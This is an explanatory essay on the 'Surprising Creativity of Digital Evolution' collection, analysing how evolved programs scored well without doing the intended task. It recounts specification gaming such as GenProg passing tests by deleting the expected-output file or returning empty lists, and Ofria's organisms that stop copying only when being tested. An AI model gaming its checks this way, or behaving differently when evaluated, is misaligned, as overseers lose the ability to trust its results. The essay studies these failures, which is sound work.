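# "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution": a collection of stories about evolved systems gaming their objectives

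## What is this collection, and how was it put together?

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, is a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms that surprised the researchers who ran them. These programs breed designs, robot controllers or simulated animals by imitating natural selection. Lehman, Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the collection, gathered the stories from colleagues and posted a first preprint in March 2018. Lehman and colleagues (2020) published the final article, with 53 authors, in the journal *Artificial Life*. In many of the stories, an evolved program or creature earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. AI safety researchers used those cases as examples of how hard it is to write an objective that matches what its author wants.

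### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a legged robot that an engineer wants to walk steadily. The engineer doesn't write the walking program by hand. Instead they choose a format for robot controllers, say a list of numbers that sets how each joint moves, and let the computer fill in a first batch at random. Most of these controllers are hopeless. The computer then runs a loop:

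1. Run every controller and measure how far the robot gets before it falls.
2. Keep the controllers that went farthest and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors' lists of numbers, perhaps mixing the lists of two parents.
4. Change a few numbers in each copy at random, and go back to step 1 with the new batch.

Most of the random changes do harm, but a few make the robot travel slightly farther. Controllers with those changes leave more copies, so the improvements accumulate over many generations.

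The measurement in step 1 is the fitness function, the automatic score that decides which candidates reproduce. It is the engineer's main way of steering the process, and it includes only what the engineer put into it, which here is distance. A controller that makes the robot topple a long way forward will beat one that takes a single careful step and then falls, so the loop will breed from the one that topples. Karl Sims ran into almost the same problem in the early 1990s, when he scored simulated creatures by their speed over the ground and got tall ones that fell over.

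Selection can also work without a score. The candidates are then small self-copying programs, usually called digital organisms, that compete for scarce resources such as processor time or memory. Programs that copy themselves successfully persist, and the others disappear. Lehman and colleagues compare scored selection to horse breeding and unscored selection to evolution in nature, which they call open-ended. Engineers mostly use scored selection, while researchers use the unscored kind to study evolution itself under easier conditions than biology allows.

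"Open-ended" also has a stricter sense. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a 2015 workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues loosely define an open-ended system as one that can keep producing new kinds of organism instead of settling into a stable state. They add that the field agrees on little beyond that. A population of self-copying programs may well reach such a state, so a system can be open-ended in the looser sense used by Lehman and colleagues without meeting this definition.

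Both arrangements fall under digital evolution, which Lehman and colleagues define as evolution in which the evolutionary process and the genetic material are digital. The definition covers physical robots that run evolved controllers, but not attempts to make life from unusual chemistry.

### When the score and the aim come apart

AI safety researchers call the toppling robot's behavior specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. Many use the term reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues prefer older comparisons, writing about the letter and the spirit of the law, a genie who grants a wish in an unwelcome way, and people who confuse the map (the score) with the territory (what they wanted).

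Lehman and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people or programs come under pressure to maximise it. Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy, and they pair his law with a similar one from Donald Campbell, who wrote about social programmes. The distance a robot covers before falling is a sensible way to compare two robots that engineers built by hand, since neither engineer was trying to exploit the measure. It can fail badly as a fitness function, because selection works through thousands of candidates and favours whatever increases the distance. Lehman and colleagues point out that a loophole is often easier to reach than the real solution, as when a robot falls instead of walking, which takes more machinery.

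### From lab talk to journal article

For a long time, researchers passed these stories on by word of mouth, within research groups and as comic relief during talks. Elizabeth Ostrowski suggested writing them down more than a decade before the preprint, in the Digital Evolution lab at Michigan State University. The organisers copied their method from Tim Taylor, the lead author of the York workshop report. For a separate 2016 review of artificial life on the web, Taylor had put out an open call for material and made co-authors of the people whose contributions were included. Clune worked on that review, along with three others who later joined the collection.

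"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" is a collection of stories about evolved systems gaming their objectives. Its organizers sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists and got about 90 submissions, from both newcomers and established researchers. From these they chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, which is why the author list is so long.

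Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why so few of these results had been published. Surprise is subjective, and many researchers think it has no place in a scientific report. The surprising result was also usually irrelevant to the study or an obstacle to it. Someone who wants to know how learning evolves has no use for a population that found a way to avoid learning, so they fix the flaw and start again. Finally, journal articles conventionally present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise. Lehman and colleagues do cite several earlier papers that reported such results, including a 1999 paper, co-written by Marc Schoenauer, with a title that describes evolutionary algorithms as "fitness function debuggers". Their remark that the phenomenon is nowhere in the academic literature is therefore too strong, though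 most of the stories do seem to have been missing from it.

The organisers also wanted to reach biologists, who often dismissed digital evolution as "only a simulation". Its practitioners usually answered with anecdotes, which were weak evidence while nobody had written them down. The aim of reaching biologists helps explain the word "creativity" in the title. Lehman and colleagues use it in a standard and fairly minimal sense, in which something is creative if it is both original and effective, even without foresight or intention.

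### What changed between the versions

Lehman and colleagues (2018) posted the preprint on 9 March 2018. They revised it twice that year and posted a fourth version in November 2019. The journal published the article in its spring 2020 issue.

The first preprint reports 27 anecdotes and the article reports 32, but only two stories with their own headings are new. One is about an exploit in the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and the other is about "bloat", the tendency of evolved programs to fill up with useless code. The rest of the difference must come from how the anecdotes were counted. The article has 27 headed stories, and several contain two or three separate incidents, so the total depends on how one splits them. The headed stories fall into four categories.

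| Category in the article | What the stories have in common | Headed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted | 5 |
| Unintended debugging | The evolved solution exploits a fault in software or hardware | 6 |
| Exceeded experimenter expectations | The solution is legitimate, and better or stranger than anyone expected | 8 |
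| Convergence with biology | The outcome resembles something in nature | 8 |

Eleven of the 27 stories with their own headings belong to the first two categories, which cover cheating, so less than half of the collection is about cheating.

In the first preprint, the first category had a livelier name, "selection gone wild". Lehman and colleagues kept that name in a revised preprint, which already had the count of 32, and replaced it only later. The new name is more sober and also more accurate, because "gone wild" suggests that the evolutionary process misbehaved, when in these cases it worked as usual and the formula was at fault. They also cut other jokes, such as a line about robots "politely" walking around walls.

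One story also changed category, from simulator bugs in the preprint to misspecified fitness functions in the article. It covers a lens design containing a piece of glass over 20 metres thick, a set of carbon atoms all stacked on the same point in space, and geologically absurd rock layers. Either category is defensible, because in the carbon experiment the physicists' energy model was the fitness function, so an error in one was an error in the other. The organisers say the categories are a rough sorting they made after reading the submissions, so a case's category shouldn't be given much weight.

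### How a written algorithm can surprise its author

A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though it is a list of unambiguous instructions. Lehman and colleagues define surprise broadly, as an outcome that differs significantly from what someone expected, whether the expectation came from intuition, past experience or a theory. They explain that algorithms can produce surprise because many programs have outcomes that nobody can predict without running them, a result they trace to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

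This is a slightly loose fit, because Turing proved that no general method can answer certain questions about every possible program, and an evolutionary algorithm that stops after a fixed number of generations doesn't raise that difficulty. The practical obstacle is that even an engineer who knows the rules of the loop would have to follow every robot and every random change in every generation to work out which controller will win, and that amounts to running the program. Lehman and colleagues make a related point about complex systems, where very simple rules can produce behaviour that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. They also suspect that everyday software misleads people into expecting programs to be predictable, since its makers design it that way.

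The collection does not show how often evolutionary algorithms surprise people. Lehman and colleagues say that they offer no formal proof and that their argument depends on the anecdotes.

### How much weight can the anecdotes bear?

Lehman and colleagues describe the collection in the abstract as "fact-checked" and as a set of first-hand accounts, and they later list validating the stories with the original scientists as one of their aims. They don't describe a procedure, say who checked a given story, or say whether anyone compared it with old code, logs or lab notes. The support varies from case to case. Many of the stories cite earlier technical papers, and some come with videos, including the one about Sims's falling creatures, but one detail about robots that hid their signals by driving behind a food source rests on personal communication alone.

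Some of the accounts are also second-hand. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip, which turned out to depend on physical quirks of that chip. Thompson is not one of the 53 authors. His circuit appears as a companion piece to a story about Babak Hodjat's software, and the retelling draws on Thompson's 1996 paper. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab ran one of the tests of an automatic program-repair tool, and the account of that test goes back to a 2013 paper by Westley Weimer, a co-author of the collection. These are small lapses from the promise of first-hand testimony, since readers can check the cited papers. But details change when people retell a good story, which was the organisers' own complaint about oral tradition.

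Readers also have to take the experimenters' word that they were surprised. Many of the results look obvious once explained, but Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. They ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway for not having seen the results coming. After the first preprint, they added that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise.

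Some of the stories were more than twenty years old when the organisers collected them, so researchers may have misremembered how surprised they were. Hindsight bias could lead them to remember less surprise than they felt, while the offer of co-authorship for a good anecdote could lead them to report more. The most useful parts of the collection don't depend on anyone's feelings. Whether a creature scored well for speed by falling over is a fact about the simulation, whatever Sims expected.

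A harder problem is that nobody counted the runs in which an evolutionary algorithm did roughly what researchers expected, or failed in some dull way. Contributors sent in the episodes that had struck them, and the organisers picked the best. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, and dozens of experienced practitioners signed the claim. But a few dozen anecdotes from around three decades of work would look much the same whether one project in three had gone this way or one in three hundred. The claim that surprise is common therefore rests on the authors' experience in the field, which the collection reports but does not measure.

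Lehman and colleagues partly concede this in the article, where they propose surveying practitioners to find out how often surprises happen. A survey that also asked about uneventful projects could be used to estimate what share of projects produce surprises, though it would still rely on self-reports. They suggest that someone could go beyond self-reports by recording physiological signals from experimenters at work and comparing those with the surprise they report, but they expect this to be expensive.

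## How did evolved systems score well without doing the task?

Lehman and colleagues group five stories under misspecified fitness functions. The researchers in these stories usually worked out how the system had scored well without doing the task. The fault was in the score or in the conditions under which the computer measured it.

### Jumping without leaving the ground

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He built on Karl Sims's 1994 work, in which evolution shapes both a creature's body and the controller that moves it. The body consists of connected blocks, and a mutation can stretch a block as easily as it can alter a movement. A change of shape can therefore raise a creature's score, which made it easy to do well on both of Krcah's measures without jumping.

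His first score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. It occasionally also produced a tall tower that stood still.

To see why the tower wins, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, at 7.5 centimetres. A 7-centimetre jump lifts it to 14.5 centimetres, so the jumper scores 14.5. A motionless tower 40 centimetres tall, with its centre of gravity also halfway up, scores 20. Any such tower taller than 29 centimetres beats the jumper.

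The score is flawed because it includes the creature's starting height. Subtracting that height would have given the tower a score of zero, but a creature that started in a crouch could still have scored by standing up. Krcah's second score instead measured the greatest height reached by the block that was nearest the ground at the start of the test. A motionless tower scores zero on this measure because its bottom block never leaves the ground.

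The second experiment produced some extremely tall creatures with scores nearly ten times better. In the output they looked like spectacular jumpers, and Krcah learned what they were doing only by watching them. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the pole turned over.

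The table compares three creatures under Krcah's two scores and under a third score that would have excluded both cheats. All figures are illustrative and in centimetres.

| Creature | Highest point of the centre of gravity | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Greatest clearance under whichever block is lowest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 tall, jumps 7 | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
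| Motionless tower, 40 tall | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling pole with a heavy head, 80 tall | 60 | 65 | close to 0 |

Krcah's second score works for a creature that stays upright, because the block that started lowest remains the lowest. When the pole turns over, that block is high in the air and the pole's head is near the floor. Measuring whichever block is lowest at each moment fixes this, and Sims had scored his own jumping creatures in much the same way. Lehman and colleagues don't report what Krcah tried next.

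Starting height also explains Sims's tall creatures that fell over. He had hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but he scored the creatures on their average ground speed over only ten simulated seconds. In another made-up example, a 10-metre tower that topples sideways moves its centre of gravity about 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second. A creature that crawls steadily at 0.3 metres per second covers only 3 metres. A taller tower travels farther, so selection keeps favouring height. Some creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving for longer.

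Sims kept the same scoring measure but let every creature collapse before measurement began, by running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached its lowest point. He took a similar precaution when two creatures competed for control of a cube, because a tall one might otherwise have won by falling onto it. A settling period would probably have stopped Krcah's pole from scoring well too, because most of its movement came from its starting height.

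### Passing the tests without repairing the program

GenProg uses evolution to repair software. Given a buggy program and a set of tests, it breeds altered copies of the program until one passes every test. *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) describes a version that works on low-level processor instructions. Most of the tests cover things the program already does correctly, and at least one triggers the bug. GenProg makes new variants by copying, deleting and swapping instructions already in the program, or by joining parts of two variants. A variant's score is a weighted sum of the tests it passes, and the tests that trigger the bug generally count for more.

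In automated program repair, the task is to fix the bug and keep everything else working, but the score covers only behaviour that somebody wrote a test for. Deletion is one of the basic mutations, so a variant can lose an untested feature in very few steps. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a keynote talk (Weimer, 2013), gave an early example that isn't in the collection. A small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. Its five tests checked ordinary behaviour such as fetching a page. GenProg removed the POST feature altogether, which closed the hole and broke none of the tests. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair.

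The sorting story has the same cause. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort, and their tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list has no items to be out of order, so the program passed. A complete test would also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input. According to Weimer's slides, which support the story, more tests led to a better repair.

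The story of the deleted files is harder to trace. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but manual inspection showed they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files gone, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all the others.

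Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues for this, but that paper doesn't mention the deletion. Schulte and colleagues ran every variant inside a virtual machine, an isolated software copy of a computer, because mutated code might do anything to the machine it runs on. They also warn that GenProg could damage behaviour that no test checks. They add that this hadn't been a problem in practice, though the web server example suggests that it had been at least once.

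Weimer's talk is the better source. On one slide, GenProg's "fix" deletes a file called trusted-output.txt and prints nothing. The slide doesn't include the detail about other programs getting full marks, so the source for that is the collection, which Schulte, Forrest and Weimer all co-wrote. People who worked on the project thus vouch for the event, and the only error is that the collection cites the wrong source for it.

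The researchers limited each program's processor time to catch infinite loops, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program never finishes, but it stays within the limit because it uses no processor time. Weimer's slides confirm this case too. A limit on elapsed time would catch such a program, and Schulte and colleagues had used an eight-second limit of this kind in their 2010 experiments.

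According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers dealt with all three problems by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour, and then got working repairs. Weimer concluded that a repair can be only as good as the weaker of the repair method and the tests. He suggested that test writers ask whether a program that is empty, loops forever or always crashes could pass. For example, an empty program would pass a test that only requires the program to finish within ten seconds.

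GenProg was still useful. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective that Forrest and Weimer co-wrote, credits it with showing that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

### When the test conditions give the answer away

A sound scoring rule can also fail if the test follows a pattern. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied why neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and whether networks with separate modules lose less. Their simulated animals met a series of objects, such as apples and mushrooms, and got a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The researchers needed networks that learn during their lifetime, so they randomised which objects were poisonous in every generation to prevent evolution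 from building the answer into a network from birth.

Some of the best networks evolved to eat edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones had almost no connections, and most of their sensory input had no effect on their behavior. They seemed to distinguish poisonous mushrooms from edible ones without seeing them. The researchers found that the items always alternated between food and poison, starting with food. A network could therefore be right every time by eating every other item, whatever the items looked like. It only had to reverse its response after each reward.

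Randomising which objects were poisonous had not stopped networks from scoring well by alternating between eating and not eating, because the order of food and poison stayed the same. The researchers then randomised the order as well, which solved the problem. If food and poison are equally common and come in random order, a network that alternates is right only about half the time. "Misspecified fitness function" is a loose label for this case, because the researchers did mean to reward animals for eating food and avoiding poison.

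Charles Ofria, at Michigan State University, needed three attempts to fix a similar problem. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations, so he had to stop replication rates from improving. These organisms compete directly, with no explicit fitness function for him to rewrite, so he added a filter. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest.

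Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the filter let them through, and they copied themselves quickly in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The comparison describes the effect well, but the organisms didn't need to know they were being tested. A random change only had to halt copying on those inputs, because the filter removed fast mutants without such a change.

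Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the rates still went up. The organisms that now passed the test performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random.

If 100 mutants each perform such a task half the time, about 50 of them perform it in the test, and the system deletes them for being too fast. The other 50 don't perform it in the test, so they stay in the main population, where they still perform it about half the time. The test happens only once per mutation, but faster copying helps the survivors in every generation. If they leave 20 per cent more copies per generation than their rivals (an invented figure), they make up for the lost half in four generations, because 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07.

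Repeating the test would have caught more of these organisms but would not have solved the problem. A mutant that performs the task half the time has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests, but one that performs it one time in twenty would pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent while the experiment ran, rather than in a separate test. The system removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because this method measured the copying itself, an organism couldn't appear slow while copying itself quickly. Lehman and colleagues don't report how much replication rates rose under the earlier filters, so the size of the effect is unknown.

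### What the experts hadn't written down

In the cases of the thick lens, the stacked carbon atoms and the absurd rock layers, the score left out something that every specialist knew. Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. An earlier article, using a different optimisation method, had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design did twice as well and met all the formal specifications, but an optical engineer would have immediately ruled out its 20-metre-thick lens. Lehman and colleagues give neither the scoring formula nor a fix, though the obvious fix is to set a maximum thickness.

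William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists' model of the forces between atoms calculated each arrangement's energy, and lower energy scored better. The algorithm found very low energies by placing all the atoms on the same point. The physicists had vetted their model well, but a model that works for every arrangement a physicist would normally try can still give nonsense when the distance between atoms is zero. The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model hadn't detected the problem. The physicists then patched the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. The next run again found very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

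Lehman and colleagues see some value in such failures, because an absurd result can push experts to state what they had taken for granted. The first patch made one such assumption explicit, that atoms cannot overlap, but it covered only the absurdity the physicists had seen.

Marc Schoenauer's team tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each layout by a standard geological criterion, based on how the waves line up, and were delighted when evolution produced very high scores. An expert then saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. Lehman and colleagues report no fix here either, and it is hard to see a simple one. A limit on a lens's thickness takes one line, but a formula for plausible geology would have to capture much of what a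 geologist has learned from looking at real rock. The failure was also harder to spot than Krcah's, because it took a specialist to see that the rocks were wrong, while anyone watching Krcah's creatures could see that they weren't jumping.

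## How did they exploit faulty simulators, and which surprises were not exploits?

A sensible fitness function can still reward the wrong thing if the simulator contains errors. Researchers often evolve robots and creatures in simulation because simulations run much faster than real time, but no simulator reproduces physics exactly, and selection favours candidates that exploit the errors. Lehman and colleagues group most of these exploits under "unintended debugging".

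### Free energy from coarse time steps

Karl Sims, whose walking creatures had scored well by falling over, also bred creatures to swim. Some reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts, which exploited errors in the Euler method, the simplest way to simulate motion. The computer cuts time into short steps, works out the forces at the start of each step, and moves everything as if nothing changed until the next one. The errors are small for slow movements but grow when a part keeps reversing direction quickly.

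A weight on a spring shows how such errors turn into energy. (This is an illustration, not Sims's own code.) Let the weight have a mass of 1, position x and velocity v, and let the spring pull it back with a force of ω²x, where a larger ω means a faster oscillation. One Euler step of length Δt gives:

new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt

The energy is ½(v² + ω²x²). With the new values put in, the mixed terms cancel, which leaves:

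new energy = (1 + (ωΔt)²) × old energy

A real weight without friction would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains some at every step. At 100 steps per second, a slow oscillation (ω = 1, or about six seconds per swing back and forth) gains 1 per cent per second. At ω = 10 it gains 1 per cent per step, so its energy grows 2.7-fold every second. Fast twitching therefore gains far more energy than slow paddling. Small parts probably helped because they are light enough for a muscle to reverse quickly. The water removed energy, which would have kept the creatures' speed from growing without limit.

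The system Sims published in 1994 uses a more accurate method, which estimates the error and shortens the step when necessary. He also had to fix the collision code, because some of his jumping creatures shot into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims links to a video of outtakes that show unexpected ways of cheating. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a reimplementation of his system on ordinary PCs and points out deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines.

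Nick Cheney's soft robots also benefited from a coarse time step, but in this case the size of the step depended on the robot's body. The robots consisted of small cells of muscle and supporting material. To save computing time, the simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with an upward force. A real springy floor slows a body as it sinks in and returns that speed as it rebounds. The simulated robots sank partway in without slowing, so the push added energy, and they vibrated swiftly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

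### Errors in arithmetic, memory and game code

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the system that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without overstressing the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected good controllers to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. In the first preprint, Lehman and colleagues add that the controllers differed greatly in how they braked, which made the high scores more suspicious.

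Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator. A controller that braked with enormous force could produce a number too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over, like a car's odometer after 999,999, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress and therefore a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity. Integers roll over, so the program probably converted the force to an integer at some point. Lehman and colleagues also don't explain how an aircraft with no braking force on it counted as stopped. Perhaps the error affected only the moment when the hook caught the cable.

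In the same year, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network that could output very large coordinates, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A board with a million squares on each side needs a terabyte of memory at one byte per square, while a list of occupied squares needs only a few bytes. Lehman and colleagues call the distant moves "nonexistent", but they were presumably legal on an infinite board, and the fault was in the opponents' programs.

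In the 2005 video game NERO, players train robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls so that the robots will evolve to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and carried them up the vertical walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

The exploits with the most detailed published results come from *Q\*bert*, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to train a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable weights. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, let each copy play, and combined the best 50 into the next version. The fitness function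 was the game's score.

In one solution, the network collects some points but doesn't finish the first level. It jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is right next to it, and the enemy follows and dies. Lehman and colleagues describe this as a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, so the network can repeat it until time runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the network does lose a life, but earns enough points for killing the enemy to gain another. If so, the game worked as programmed and the loophole was in its scoring rules, which would make this a case of a misspecified fitness function. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored both accounts, so it is hard to say which is right.

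The other solution depends on a bug that was new to the researchers. The network finishes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. For reasons that Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't explain, the game doesn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blink and the score rises so quickly that the on-screen counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolls over repeatedly. According to Lehman and colleagues, this raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. They add that the original developers of *Q\*bert* hadn't known about the bug, though those developers had worked on a different version.

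The network didn't reliably reach a million points. It scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in a short random delay at the start. Its average across all 30 was about 263,000, still about eleven times the old record. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 17,000 and 5,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried seven other games and report no bugs in them. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

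Exploits can help researchers find faults they would otherwise have missed. Feldt went on to propose using evolution to search for unusual behaviour in software and to help engineers refine their requirements. Other researchers later recognised his papers as important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search methods such as evolution to tasks like testing programs. Weimer gave his 2013 talk on the repair tool GenProg at a symposium in this field.

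A tester can search for faults directly, for example by giving the highest scores to inputs that crash a program. An ordinary evolutionary experiment is a less thorough test, because selection favours only faults that raise the score. Sims thought evolving creatures was an amusing way to debug a physics simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one.

### Exploit or valid solution?

A score that looks too good can come from a correct solution. Babak Hodjat tried out a distributed computing system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program has to output a selected input signal. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to be correct, so the experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, as in Feldt's case. They tested one solution on every possible case, and it was always right. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated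 them.

Lehman and colleagues call a solution legitimate if it goes beyond what the experimenters expected without subverting their intent or exploiting a latent bug. Applying this definition requires knowing what the experimenters wanted, which is sometimes unclear.

Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. MAP-Elites sorts behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell, so it produces a large repertoire instead of a single solution. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. But some evolved movements hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers open, so that they held it firmly. The arm could then carry the box to many more places.

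Lehman and colleagues wrote in the first preprint that forcing the gripper open exceeded the experimenters' expectations, but in the article they wrote that it undermined the experimenters' intent. Either could be true. It was a useful discovery if the aim was to find out what the arm could still do when damaged, but it spoiled the experiment if the aim was to study pushing without grasping.

The same story includes an arm that Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved in 1996 to reach targets in mid-air. A bug in their modified simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution took five times as long as before. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the target. This behavior led the researchers to the bug, but it wasn't an exploit, because the bug had made the task harder.

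Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could quickly find one that still worked after damage. Each cell in the MAP-Elites grid stood for a different combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. Evolution filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

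According to the first preprint, the six numbers were supposed to measure how much the robot used each leg. If so, the measure failed for the elbow walker, which scored zero even though it used its legs to walk. But the article's main text mentions only contact between the feet and the ground, and by that standard the robot did exactly what the researchers asked. Either way, the gait suited the experiment's purpose, because a robot with damaged feet might need it.

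Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense the nutrients under them and which way to turn, but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. In one run, an organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues consider this an elegant and valid solution. A fixed count presumably works only on a trail of the right length, much as the simulated animals that ate every other item depended on a fixed order of food and poison. But counting steps is a way of navigating a trail, which is what the researchers wanted, whereas eating every other item made learning unnecessary in an experiment about learning.

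Adrian Thompson's circuit relied on physical quirks of the chip on which it evolved, but it was not an exploit, because using them was the point of the experiment. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson wanted evolution to freely use the silicon's physical behaviour, without the restrictions that make circuits manageable for human designers. He used 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasted about 100,000 nanoseconds.

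The computer loaded every candidate onto the real chip and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. This score had a loophole that the collection doesn't mention. Small measurement effects gave some credit to useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted the formula so that these circuits scored zero. The output looked perfect after about 4,100 generations. When he analysed the best circuit from generation 5,000, he found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. He suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

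Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution, with small errors at hotter and colder temperatures. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

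Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used a similar method on modern chips in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, and found that their evolved circuit depended more strongly on the individual chip. They evolved the circuit to produce pulses at a set frequency, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output at all, and the third gave a completely different frequency. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips, at frequencies within about 6 per cent of each other.

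Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, but a manufacturer would have needed one that worked on every chip of the same type, and the score didn't reward that. Thompson planned to change the score by testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

### Surprises without a loophole

Most of the other stories involve no loophole. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots that reached a light by spinning, which worked better at high speed than the textbook design and coped better with differences between robots. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that used blue lights to signal where food was, and some competing robots evolved to light up at poison instead. Peter Bentley evolved dance music and the design for a table that stayed in use for nearly two decades. An art exhibition gave an award to evolved images. Kenneth Stanley was breeding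 pictures of an alien face when the eyes began to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. This gave him the idea for novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates for being different rather than for getting closer to a goal.

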